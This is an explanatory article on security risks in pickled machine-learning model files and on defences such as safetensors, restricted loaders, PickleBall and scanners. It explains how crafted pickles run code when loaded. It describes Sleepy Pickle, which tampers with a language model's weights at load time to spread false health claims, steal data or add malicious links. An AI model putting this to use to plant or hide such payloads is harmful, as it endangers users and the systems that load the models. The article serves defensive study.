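# Protecting pickled and other saved machine-learning models from white-box attack

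## What a saved model file contains and who might open it

A machine-learning model is a rule for turning inputs into predictions, which a computer has worked out from past examples. Organisations store their models, such as credit scorers and chatbots, as files that a program loads into memory when it needs to use them. Many of these files use pickle, the storage format that comes with the Python programming language. Anyone who can read a pickled model file gets the workings of the model, and sometimes records about the people whose data went into it. A separate danger is that someone could replace the file and run their own code on the machine that opens it.

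### An example model

A hypothetical benefits office wants to choose which claims to check manually. It has thousands of old claims, and its staff know which were fraudulent. For each claim, they also know whether the account is new, how many claims the person made in the past year and how many years the person has lived at their address.

Training means letting a program search for the numbers that make a rule fit those old cases as well as possible. The numbers it settles on are the model's parameters. The office uses logistic regression, an old and simple method, which multiplies each input by a weight (its coefficient), adds a constant (the intercept) and converts the total into a probability. Suppose training gives this:

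z = −2.0 + 1.5 × (new account) + 0.8 × (claims in the past year) − 0.4 × (years at address)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

"New account" is 1 for a new account and 0 for any other. The office flags a claim when p is at least 0.5, which is mathematically the same as z being at least 0. A person with a new account, two claims in the past year and one year at their address scores z = 0.7, so p is about 0.67 and the office checks the claim. A person with an older account, one claim and five years at their address scores z = −3.2, so p is about 0.04 and the claim goes through. The parameters from a real fit would be long decimals instead of round figures, and a large neural network would have billions of them instead of four, but this example is enough for most of what follows.

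### How the model becomes a file

While the training program is running, the model exists in memory as a model object containing the parameters, the settings and anything else the software library attached to them. The object is lost when the program ends, so to avoid retraining for every prediction, the program first turns the object into bytes that it can store or send. This is called serialisation. Turning the bytes back into an object is called deserialisation, or loading.

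Pickle stores a set of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python follows them when it loads the file, which is why a doctored pickle can run code. According to the documentation of Python's *pickle* module, a pickle of an object contains that object's own data but only the name of its class (the code that defines how such objects behave). The benefits office's file therefore holds four numbers and a label identifying the model as a logistic regression from scikit-learn, a popular free library of standard machine-learning methods. The code that does the arithmetic comes from the copy of scikit-learn on the loading machine. This makes pickles awkward to move around, since scikit-learn's *Model persistence* guide says there is no supported way to load a model under a different version of the library. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can install the right version for free.

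Pickle became the usual way to save Python models mostly because it comes with Python, accepts nearly any Python object, and takes only two or three lines of code. An older edition of the scikit-learn guide showed how to pickle a trained classifier, then load it and get the same prediction. For models with large arrays of numbers, that edition suggested joblib, a library for caching and parallel work whose save function uses pickle underneath. Joblib's *Serialization and memory-mapped loading* page explains that several worker processes on a busy server can share one copy of a model's arrays on disk instead of each holding a copy in memory, which can save gigabytes per worker for a big model. The same page describes the loading function as "not for distributing models to end users", a restriction that is easy to miss for anyone who learned joblib from a tutorial.

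PyTorch, the main library for neural networks, also uses pickle. According to a reply in the forum thread *Is new serialization format documented?*, PyTorch's predecessor, which was written in Lua, had its own save format. The reply says that depending on pickle gives PyTorch robust saving that follows Python's conventions, but less control. The file layout has changed since then. As PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) sets out, the save function has written a zip archive by default since version 1.6.0, with the large arrays in separate entries and a pickle in an entry called data.pkl. A file ending in .pt or .pth therefore usually contains a pickle, even if it doesn't look like one.

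Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, examined 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories in a March 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found 22,834 model files and classed 59% of them as using unsafe formats. Their unsafe group includes NumPy arrays and ONNX, a format for exchanging models between frameworks, neither of which is a kind of pickle. Files from pickle, joblib and PyTorch's save function make up about 8,600 of the total, or 38%, and only seven of those are joblib files. The count covers models that people chose to publish, so it provides little evidence about the scikit-learn models on companies' internal drives.

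### What is in the file

If the benefits office trains its model in scikit-learn on a table with named columns, keeps the default settings and pickles the result, the file holds roughly the following. The attribute names come from scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* reference page.

| Item in the pickle | Value in the example | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | LogisticRegression | The kind of model, and so its structure |
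| coef_ | 1.5, 0.8, −0.4 | The coefficients |
| intercept_ | −2.0 | The constant |
| classes_ | 0, 1 | The possible answers (0 = pass, 1 = flag) |
| n_features_in_ | 3 | The number of inputs |
| feature_names_in_ | new_account, claims_past_year, years_at_address | The column names, in order |
| n_iter_ | A whole number | How many rounds training took |
| Settings | C = 1.0, solver = lbfgs, max_iter = 100 and others | The choices made before training |
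| Library version | The version of scikit-learn in use | Lets a later version warn of a mismatch |

The file contains the feature names only if every column heading was text. If the office had trained the model on numbers without column headings, a reader would see three coefficients but not which features they multiply. That would be a modest obstacle, since someone who knows benefits work could guess the features.

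The pickle does not contain the 0.5 cut-off. Scikit-learn's prediction function returns 1 when z is above zero, and that comparison is in the library's code. The office's rule is "at least 0.5", so the two differ when z is exactly zero, as it is in exact arithmetic for an older account with three claims and one year at the address. To follow its own rule, the office has to get a probability from the model and make the comparison in the program that calls it. Many teams instead save the threshold with the model, particularly when they have tuned it to an unusual value like 0.37, and then anyone who reads the file gets the threshold too.

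Real files tend to hold more than this one. Scikit-learn users often chain the model to its preprocessing steps in a "pipeline" and pickle the whole thing. A step that rescales incomes contains the average income in the training data. A step that turns text into numbers contains a list of words from the training documents, which may include surnames. Saved neural networks can also contain statistics from training. PyTorch recommends saving a network's "state dict", a table of its parameters and certain running statistics. For one common type of layer, those statistics are the means and variances of the values that passed through it in training.

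Some saved models contain rows of their training data. Nearest-neighbour models store their training cases because they make predictions by looking up the most similar ones, and support vector machines store some of theirs. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, print the saved form of a very simple linear regression with all four training observations visible. An unmodified scikit-learn logistic regression stores none, so the example file contains no claimants' records.

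A saved file can also include data by accident. In an example on the PyTorch page, a programmer takes the first five values of a 999-value array and saves the result. The file contains all 999 values, because the short array shares the long one's storage and the save function writes out all of that storage. The page treats this as a matter of file size, but it can also give the file's recipient 994 values that the sender did not mean to share.

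Anyone who can copy a pickle file can read it, though some people assume it is private because it is binary and looks like gibberish in a text editor. Python includes a module, pickletools, that lists a pickle's contents instruction by instruction without loading it.

### White-box and black-box access

Security researchers sort attacks on models by how much the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can inspect a model's parameters and structure, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see what comes back. Other writers call these open-box and closed-box. Ritchie and colleagues use "sighted" and "blind" in their writing for managers of trusted research environments, which are secure facilities where researchers analyse confidential data and staff check what leaves.

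*Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, treats the two as ends of a scale. At the open end, the attacker knows the model's full architecture, weights and biases (for the benefits model, the form of the equation, the three coefficients and the intercept). At the closed end, the attacker starts with no knowledge and can only query the model and see its decision. Most people are somewhere between, and their position can change. In the centre's example, an attacker learns how a system prepares its data, perhaps just the shape of the input, and so moves closer to the open end without touching the model.

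In the benefits office example, a claimant who learns only whether the office checked their claim is near the closed end. A former employee who remembers that the model is a logistic regression, and which three inputs it uses, is much closer to the open end, because only four numbers remain unknown. Anyone who has the pickle is at the open end, whatever they knew before, but even they may not know how an input was defined. The file has a column called new_account, but the office's data-preparation code determines whether "new" means thirty days or six months. Unless that code comes with the model, the reader has to find out some other way.

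### Reading the file and writing it

People often call pickle insecure without saying which of two risks they mean. The first is read risk, where someone who can read the file learns from it. This can harm the model's owner, who may have spent a lot on training or may depend on outsiders not knowing how the model makes decisions. It can also harm the people in the training data, if the file contains information about them or allows someone to infer it. The second is write risk, where someone who can create or change the file harms whoever loads it. Loading a pickle can run any code the attacker chooses, with the permissions of the program that loads it. Less noticeably, the attacker may change some parameters so that the model gives wrong answers.

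The National Cyber Security Centre recommends thinking through a machine-learning system in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are older categories from computer security. Read risk concerns confidentiality, while write risk concerns integrity (whether this is still the model we trained) and availability (whether it still runs). Because a pickle can run code when it is loaded, its write risk also extends to everything else on the machine that the loading program can reach. The two risks also need different remedies. Moving the benefits model from a pickle to a plain list of numbers would remove the attacker's chance to run code, but the coefficients would be at least as easy to read.

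Two cases show how much read risk and write risk can differ. In the first, an analyst in another team has read-only access to the shared folder where the office keeps its model. This stops the analyst from altering the file that everyone else loads, but it does not reduce read risk. The analyst can copy the pickle to a laptop, see everything in the table above, and run the model on as many imaginary claims as they like, leaving no trace on the office's systems except perhaps a record of the copying. If the office had used a nearest-neighbour model, the copy would also contain past claims. The analyst is also exposed to write risk, because if somebody else has tampered with the file, loading it will harm the analyst's laptop as well as any other machine that loads it.

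In the second case, an outsider has obtained an upload key for the office's cloud storage. The key lets them upload and overwrite files but not download them. Such keys exist because automated systems often only need to deliver files. The outsider has no white-box access to the model, but they can replace its file with a pickle of their own, and the office's server will run the code in that pickle the next time it loads the model. The code runs as part of the server's program, so it can read whatever that program can read, which might include other models, a backup of this one or the claims database. Write access can therefore become read access, even without permission to download. The analyst in the first case has no comparable way to change the office's file.

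An outsider who doesn't know the model is more likely to be noticed. If their replacement expects the wrong number of inputs, it will fail at the first claim and someone will investigate, though by then the code will have run. An attacker who can both read and write the file can copy the real model, add their instructions and put it back with every parameter unchanged. The National Cyber Security Centre notes that attackers can exploit a model file through serialisation without affecting the model itself. In that case, the office would find nothing wrong by testing the model's predictions.

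## Why loading a pickle can run code

Some of the instructions in a pickle make Python call a function chosen by whoever wrote the file. An attacker who replaces the benefits office's model file can therefore run code on the office's server when the server loads it.

### How Python rebuilds an object

Comments in the source code of pickletools, which remotebranch.eu mirrors, describe a pickle as a program for a very simple virtual machine, a computer that exists only in software. The machine carries out each instruction, or opcode, once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It can't repeat steps, choose between them or do arithmetic. It keeps the objects it is working on in a stack, where each new object goes on top, and objects it will need again in a numbered list called the memo.

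The Python documentation's *pickletools* page lists the opcodes in a pickle of the pair (1, 2). The first opcode gives the version of the format, and the next two put the numbers 1 and 2 on the stack. The fourth replaces both numbers with the pair, and the fifth copies the pair to the memo. The last, STOP, returns the object on top of the stack to the program loading the pickle. None of these opcodes calls a function, so a pickle made only of opcodes like these couldn't run an attacker's code.

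Pickle has opcodes for numbers, text and lists, but none for a scikit-learn model. For such an object, the file gives the name of a class or function, and Python looks the name up, importing the module that contains it if necessary. The opcode for this lookup is GLOBAL, or STACK_GLOBAL in newer pickles. The REDUCE opcode then takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result on the stack. Even an untampered file of the benefits model uses REDUCE, because the model's coefficients are in a NumPy array, which pickle rebuilds by calling a NumPy function.

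The calls get into the file through a method named \_\_reduce\_\_. When pickle saves an object, it can call the object's \_\_reduce\_\_ method to find out how to rebuild the object. According to Python's documentation, the method usually returns a function and its arguments, plus up to four optional items such as the object's attributes. Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments to the file.

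Pickle doesn't check that the function returned by \_\_reduce\_\_ has anything to do with the object. An attacker can therefore write a class whose \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns any function. The method runs on the attacker's computer when they save an object of that class, and the function it returned runs on the victim's computer when the victim loads the file. The victim doesn't need a copy of the attacker's class, because the file contains only the function's name and its arguments.

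### A harmless example

Suppose someone adds a call to Python's print function, which displays text on the screen, at the start of the benefits model's pickle. Leaving out some bookkeeping, loading the file goes like this:

| Opcode | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL builtins print | Looks up the function named print | print |
| BINUNICODE "hello" | Adds a piece of text | print, "hello" |
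| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text up as the function's arguments | print, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Calls print, which displays "hello" and returns nothing useful | None |
| POP | Discards the result | Empty |
| The model's original opcodes | Build the logistic regression | The model |
| STOP | Hands the model to the program | Empty |

The word "hello" appears at the fourth step, when there is no model on the stack and the office's program is still waiting for the load to finish. In *Never a dill moment*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a similar test from 2021. The company inserted a print call into a pickled list, and loading the file displayed "Hello World!" and then the list.

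So if a program loads a file and then checks whether it received a logistic regression, the check comes too late. Code can also run even when loading fails with an error. ReversingLabs, another security company, made a pickle that creates a small text file, then damaged the pickle just before its final opcode. Loading it produced an error, but the text file was already on the disk.

Because pickle stores functions by name, an attacker can only call functions that exist on the victim's machine. This barely limits the attacker, because Python comes with functions that run text as code and others that pass text to the operating system as a command, and the attacker can supply that text as an argument. The pickle machine has no loops or conditionals, but the called function is ordinary Python and can use both. Looking up a function also carries some risk because, as Trail of Bits points out,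 importing a module runs the code in it, whether or not the pickle goes on to call anything.

### Why this is not a bug

Pickle can save almost any Python object because it can call almost any Python function to rebuild one. A version that never called functions would be safer, but it couldn't load the benefits model.

More than twenty years ago, the *3.14.6 Security* section of the Python 2.2 documentation advised against unpickling text from doubtful sources. When a user complained about pickle's security in the Python bug tracker's *Security review of pickle/marshal docs* (2001), the developer Jeremy Hylton replied that the user was requesting a new feature. As far as he could tell, pickle was never designed to load untrusted data safely.

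Pickle had some checks at the time, which refused to call certain functions unless a programmer had marked them as safe. Python's creator, Guido van Rossum (2003), described these as "pseudo security features" in *new features for 2.3?* and wanted to remove them. He called unpickling data from an untrusted source "insane". Python 2.3 dropped the checks because, according to comments on remotebranch.eu, nobody had done the analysis needed to guarantee safety and no use of pickle justified the effort.

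Since then the developers have mostly revised the warning. Until Python's *bpo-37977* (2019), the documentation described pickle as insecure against "erroneous or maliciously constructed data", which a hurried reader could take to mean that a bad file might crash the program. The current warning is blunter: "The pickle module is not secure. Only unpickle data you trust." It adds that a malicious pickle can run arbitrary code during loading.

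This leaves the decision with whoever loads the file. Trail of Bits raised its concerns with PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. The maintainers said they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. Trail of Bits thought this wasn't enough, partly because many people who use models have no background in security. Its argument has since gained support. There are now data-only formats such as safetensors, scanners that look for suspicious pickles, and loaders that accept only approved names, but Python's ordinary pickle.load still follows whatever instructions it finds.

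### What the code can reach

The attacker's function runs with the permissions of the program that loaded the file. On the benefits office's server, it can read the claims passing through memory, the files on the disk, and the password for the claims database if the program has one. It can send all this elsewhere if the server can connect to the internet. On an analyst's laptop, it can read the analyst's documents and any saved keys for cloud storage. If the analyst can write to the shared folder, the function can too, and it may then replace other people's models.

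Trail of Bits built a demonstration in which loading a PyTorch model lists the files in the current folder and sends them to another computer. The company also warned about cloud services that run customers' models, naming Microsoft's Azure ML. If such a service doesn't separate its customers properly, one customer's pickle might be able to copy another's models.

The harm depends on what the program loading the pickle is able to do. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) notes that an attacker usually doesn't know what kind of machine the code will run on, and that limited permissions, isolation and blocked outgoing connections can prevent serious damage. A server program that can read only its own model and can't contact the internet gives an intruder little to steal, but the attacker's code can still interfere with the claims it receives and the answers it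 returns.

### Changing the model as it loads

A 2024 article from Trail of Bits describes Sleepy Pickle, a technique that uses code in a pickle file to alter the model in memory. The code can change some of the weights or replace the functions that handle the model's inputs and outputs.

The company tried this on GPT-2-XL, an older language model from 2019. Its code changed a small subset of the weights so that the model would output the claim that drinking bleach cures flu, while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. The addition can take up less than 0.1% of the file. In two more demonstrations, replaced functions recorded users' private data and added malicious links to web page summaries. All were proofs of concept.

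The benefits model has far fewer numbers to change. If code in the pickle set the coefficient for a new account to 0 instead of 1.5, the claimant who scored z = 0.7 earlier would score −0.8. The estimated probability of fraud would fall from about 0.67 to 0.31, and the claim would go through unchecked.

An attacker who can write to the file could also edit that coefficient directly. Comparing the stored coefficients with the originals would reveal that edit, but not a change that the pickle's code makes only in memory. Comparing the whole file with a trusted copy, byte by byte, would reveal the extra opcodes. The code can also corrupt models that the same program has loaded from other files, even if the pickle itself contains no model, as Trail of Bits points out.

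### Malicious files people have found

Attackers have put malicious pickles on public sites, though the published evidence is mostly about the files and hardly at all about victims.

In January 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models to Hugging Face, which removed them in less than 24 hours. Both contained code for a reverse shell, which connects the victim's machine to the attacker's, at an address fixed in the code, and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. PyTorch's standard load function couldn't open the files. ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a test of a new method than an attack on a particular target, and it doesn't identify anyone who loaded them.

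The files described in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, a report last updated in July 2026, look more like preparation for a real attack. Rapid7, also a security company, traced several PyTorch files to one Hugging Face account. Loading them ran commands that downloaded a Linux remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. The trojan used VShell, a remote-control framework that other attackers had used before. Rapid7 gives the sizes of three of the pickles, which were between 495 and 1,583 bytes. That is far too small for a useful neural network, so anyone expecting a working model would soon have been suspicious. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files. Rapid7 names no victims either.

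A third item from 2026 is a flaw in PyTorch Image Models, a Hugging Face library for image recognition. Its users load checkpoints, which are saved copies of a network's parameters. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code* (2026), a malicious checkpoint could run code with the permissions of the program that opened it, but the victim would have to open a malicious file or visit a malicious page. The flaw came to light without any known attack. A researcher reported it on 5 February, the advisory appeared on 30 July, and version 1.0.26 fixes it. Python's developers consider this behaviour normal in pickle, but it can count as a vulnerability in a library that passes untrusted files to pickle.

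None of this shows how often people load malicious pickles. Organisations that are broken into often keep quiet about it, and some never find out which file caused it. The lack of named victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

### Code that comes alongside the model

Loading a downloaded model can run code even if the model doesn't use pickle. Some models have an unusual structure that the standard libraries don't support, so their developers publish Python files with them. To load such a model, the user sets an option, usually `trust_remote_code`, that allows those files to run. Storing the parameters in a safer format doesn't prevent this, because the code is in separate files.

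In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They collected the file lists and tags of every repository on five sites, then selected the repositories that had a tag for custom code or file names that suggested it. For one of the sites, OpenMMLab, they included every repository.

| Site | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
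|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The total is about 46,000 repositories, but it may include some models twice because OpenCSG copies repositories from other sites. The repositories contained 128,487 Python files. The researchers traced which files could run during loading and kept 67,009 of them.

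They then ran three programs that search code for weaknesses, and a fourth, YARA, that looks for signs of malware. Bandit, one of the three, flagged 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings there concerned a minor point of programming style. Semgrep flagged 1,691, and its findings are more relevant to pickle, since about 65% of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face were unsafe deserialisation. Code that a user has agreed to run may therefore load a pickle the user doesn't know about.

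YARA flagged 2,562 Hugging Face repositories. Over 80% of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format, and the researchers don't regard the results as clear evidence of malware. The study is good evidence of how much code runs when people load models, but not of how much of that code is malicious.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions among developers. Some developers had agreed to run a stranger's code without realising it, because they thought that trust_remote_code only let the library read a description of the model.

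### "We only load our own models"

A team that trains its own models could argue that none of this applies to it. The benefits office, for example, downloads nothing from Hugging Face, and its staff have no reason to attack their own server.

But Python's warning covers data that "could have been tampered with" as well as data from untrusted sources. The office knows who trained the model, but the server loads any file with the right name in the right place. If someone has replaced that file since training, the server runs the replacement. Trail of Bits lists several ways this can happen. An attacker might intercept the file on its way across a network, compromise a supplier, trick an employee, or break into one machine and use it to reach the next. An employee might also replace the file on purpose.

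A model that a team calls "our own" may also have started as someone else's. Many teams download a model and train it further on their own data. Any code in the downloaded file ran when they loaded it, on the machine that produces their models. Siddiq and colleagues also describe an attacker who alters the copy of a downloaded model in a computer's local cache. Checking the original on the public site again would not reveal the change, because only the cached copy was altered.

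The documentation suggests signing pickles with HMAC, which calculates a short code from the file and a secret key. If the file changes, the code no longer matches. The server has to check the code before it loads the pickle, and the key has to be stored where an attacker can't read it and use it to sign their own file. Even then, a valid signature only means that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it.

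If everyone who can replace the model file can already change the program that loads it, a malicious pickle gives them no new power, because they could put the same code in the program. In many organisations, though, a dozen analysts can upload a model, while only two or three engineers can change the server's software. If the server loads these models with pickle, any of those analysts, or anyone who steals one of their passwords, can run code on it.

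## Data-only formats, restricted loaders and scanners

The benefits office could stop uploaded models from running code on its server by switching to a data-only format, which holds the model's numbers and has no way to call a function. If it has to keep using pickle, it could use a restricted loader, which blocks calls to anything outside an approved list. It could also run a scanner over each file and load only the ones that pass.

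### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header comes next, in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, one array after another. For the benefits model, the header could look like this:

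```
{"coef":      {"dtype": "F64", "shape": [1, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]},
 "intercept": {"dtype": "F64", "shape": [1],    "data_offsets": [24, 32]}}
```

F64 means each number takes up 64 bits, or eight bytes, so the three coefficients fill the first 24 bytes after the header and the intercept fills the next eight. The whole file is less than 250 bytes.

A program that loads a safetensors file reads the header, checks that the array positions listed there make sense and copies the numbers into memory. Safetensors has no equivalent of the pickle opcodes that look up and call functions. An attacker could name an array "os.system", after a Python function that runs operating-system commands, but the loader would only create an array with that name. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PICKLEBALL* that independent auditors have examined the format and that experts consider it secure.

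The file doesn't contain the formula, so the loading program must already know that the numbers belong to a logistic regression. For the benefits model, supplying the formula takes a few lines of code. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) point out that developers have to share a neural network's structure separately, which is inconvenient. If they share it as Python files, the user must again run a stranger's code.

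Converting an old pickle also carries some risk, because the usual way is to load the pickle first, which runs any malicious code in it. The benefits office can avoid this by saving to safetensors straight from its training program. It is safer to convert a downloaded model on an isolated machine. Conversion tools can have flaws too. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models. A conversion function used text from outside to run Python code without checking the text properly, so anyone who converted a malicious checkpoint could run an attacker's code.

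### ONNX and GGUF

ONNX stores the calculation as well as the numbers. An ONNX file describes a series of standard operations, such as multiplying two arrays, and the program that loads the file supplies the code for each one. The benefits model would become a linear classification operation with the coefficients and intercept attached. The server could then run the model without scikit-learn installed. Kellas and colleagues say that attackers could abuse some ONNX operations in particular settings, but that nobody has observed a real attack of this kind.

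GGUF, a format introduced in August 2023, is popular for running language models on personal computers. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* explains that a GGUF file can contain chat templates and system instructions as well as weights. A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, so a GGUF file with a template isn't purely data. The security company JFrog gives an example of a template that runs a command on the computer if the loading program doesn't sandbox it (restrict what it can do).

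Even a file that contains only data can exploit a mistake in the program that reads it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an arithmetic error in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running GGUF models. A file could make the program read or write outside the intended area of memory, which sometimes lets an attacker run code. The developers have fixed the error, and they can fix similar mistakes without changing the format.

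### Loading only what is on a list

Python's pickle loader looks up each class or function name with a method called find_class. A programmer can replace this method with one that checks the name against a list and stops loading if the name isn't there. Ohayon and colleagues print a short example that allows five built-in types, such as range and set. This loader would be very safe, but it would reject the benefits model because NumPy isn't on the list. It is hard to write a list that contains everything a legitimate model needs and nothing an attacker can use.

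PyTorch's load function has a restricted mode, controlled by a setting called weights_only. The setting appeared in version 1.13 and has been on by default since version 2.6. It allows a small set of PyTorch's own functions and types, which is enough for an ordinary state dict. Users whose models need something else can add names to the allowed list, but they must work out for themselves which names are safe. They can also set weights_only to False, which brings back ordinary pickle.

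Sometimes a library's maintainers make that choice for its users. Kellas and colleagues found that the maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, had turned off weights_only in their own loading function because their models needed names that PyTorch doesn't allow. People who load a flair model as the documentation recommends therefore lose the protection, probably without knowing it.

Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, avoids pickle by storing a model as a zip archive that contains its arrays and a JSON description of the object, including the names of its types. The loader compares those names with a list of types it trusts by default. If a name isn't on the list, the loader stops with an error, and the user can approve the name or give up on the file. The benefits model should load without any approvals, because LogisticRegression and NumPy arrays are on the default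 list. For a team that wants a complete scikit-learn object back, skops is easier than safetensors, though a hurried user might approve a dangerous type just to clear the error.

Fickling, a free tool from Trail of Bits, adds a list of harmless imports to pickle itself. With one extra line at the start of a program, it checks every name that a pickle tries to import against the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* describes how the company built the list from imports in 3,000 pickle files, which it collected from the most popular Hugging Face repositories. To count as harmless, an import must not be able to run code, read or change an object's attributes, reach other Python objects or start another round of deserialisation.

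In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught all the malicious files, which the company had made by inserting attacks into clean files. It also passed 99% of the clean files, but these came from public repositories, and Fickling might be more likely to wrongly flag a private model with unusual parts.

### PickleBall

People still use pickle even though safer formats exist. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories with only pickle models accounted for more than 400 million downloads a month, and that number was rising.

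They then tested how many of these models weights_only would block. They were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that isn't on PyTorch's default list. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so many people have a reason to turn the protection off.

PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built in response, makes two lists for each kind of model, one of names that the pickle may import and one of functions that it may call. It derives them from the source code of the model's library and doesn't need the training program, which developers don't usually publish.

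PickleBall keeps a queue of classes to examine, starting with the class that the user expects to load. If a class has a \_\_reduce\_\_ method, PickleBall puts the function that the method returns on both lists and queues the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it puts the class on the import list and queues the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes. It examines each class once and stops when the queue is empty.

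The paper illustrates this with a toy library in which a Model class has a single attribute, a Tensor, or array of numbers. Tensor's \_\_reduce\_\_ method returns a function that reads weights from a file. PickleBall examines Model first, finds no \_\_reduce\_\_ method, puts Model on the import list and adds Tensor to the queue. It then examines Tensor and puts the weight-reading function on both lists. The queue is then empty, so the lists are complete. If a pickle of this model tries to call os.system, PickleBall raises an error.

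The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a user only has to repeat it when the library changes. It can miss names that a benign model needs, because Python lets programs add attributes to an object at any time. PickleBall therefore replaces each unlisted name with a placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. Twelve flair models loaded this way because their unlisted parts were left over from training and weren't used afterwards.

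Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. It blocked every malicious model and correctly loaded 201 (79.8%) of the harmless ones. PyTorch's weights_only also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 (62.3%) harmless ones. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were models from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library, whose files refer to the same classes by inconsistent names. For the other 14 libraries, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models (96%).

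It is less clear how PickleBall would do against an attacker who knew about it. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from Hugging Face and had already been identified by two scanners, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. None was designed to get past PickleBall. Each of PickleBall's lists also allows at least 61 functions, while the harmless models called only between 2 and 11. An attacker might be able to do damage by combining permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues don't know of anyone who has done so.

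Ohayon and colleagues raise the same problem, and also object that PickleBall trusts the library's source code. If an attacker has tampered with the library, the attacker's functions could end up on the list. This is true, but it is a weak argument against PickleBall, because a tampered library can run the attacker's code as soon as someone imports it.

The 16 libraries don't include scikit-learn, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of them by hand before the analysis would work. For the benefits office, skops would be the simpler choice.

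### Scanners

A typical scanner reads a pickle without loading it and compares the functions named in it with a list of dangerous ones. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results to visitors. This puts no burden on users and doesn't stop harmless models from loading, but a list of dangerous functions is never complete. Trail of Bits showed this by uploading a malicious test file that Hugging Face's scanners didn't flag.

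Scanners have also missed real attacks, including the two reverse-shell models that ReversingLabs reported in 2025. Screenshots suggest the models had been online for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face improved its scanner afterwards. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), by an individual researcher, describes a malicious pickle that had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either found nothing wrong with it or not finished checking it.

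SafePickle, from Ohayon and colleagues, uses a machine-learning model instead of a list of names. The model is trained to tell malicious pickles from harmless ones by the percentage of the file's opcodes that each opcode makes up. The researchers collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 648 harmless and 79 malicious, then trained several models on some of the files and tested them on others. The best model missed 12.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones. These percentages fit a test with only 16 malicious files, in which case one more miss would have raised the miss rate to nearly 19%.

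The same model did worse on the files from the PickleBall study, missing 7% of the malicious files and flagging 39.2% of the harmless ones. The table compares this with the results Kellas and colleagues published for PickleBall, weights_only and two scanners. One of those scanners, ModelTracer, by Casey and colleagues, runs each file to see what it does.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected |
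|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0% | 20.2% |
| weights_only | Restricted loader | 0% | 37.7% |
| SafePickle | Scanner | 7% | 39.2% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 47.6% | 0% |

Ohayon and colleagues nevertheless rank SafePickle above PickleBall on these files, with an F1 score of 81.22% against 76.09%. The F1 score combines the share of malicious files that a tool catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The usual formula, applied to the published error rates, gives about 59% for SafePickle and 76% for PickleBall. On this evidence PickleBall is the better tool, though SafePickle is easier to set up and caught all nine files that the researchers built to defeat ordinary scanners.

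Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 16 of 252 harmless models, while Ohayon and colleagues found that it flagged every harmless model in a nearly identical set. The two teams must have run the tool differently or counted its warnings differently. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither set of figures is a sound basis for choosing a scanner.

A scanner is still worth running on downloaded files because it is quick and catches some attacks. But if it misses a malicious pickle and the user then loads the file with ordinary pickle, nothing else stops the code from running. When a restricted loader makes a mistake, it usually refuses to load a harmless model.

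### The other files in a repository

Most repositories on Hugging Face contain a weights file and a file called config.json, which lists settings such as the number of layers in the network. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how an attacker could use config.json to run code, even though it is ordinary JSON with no instructions in it.

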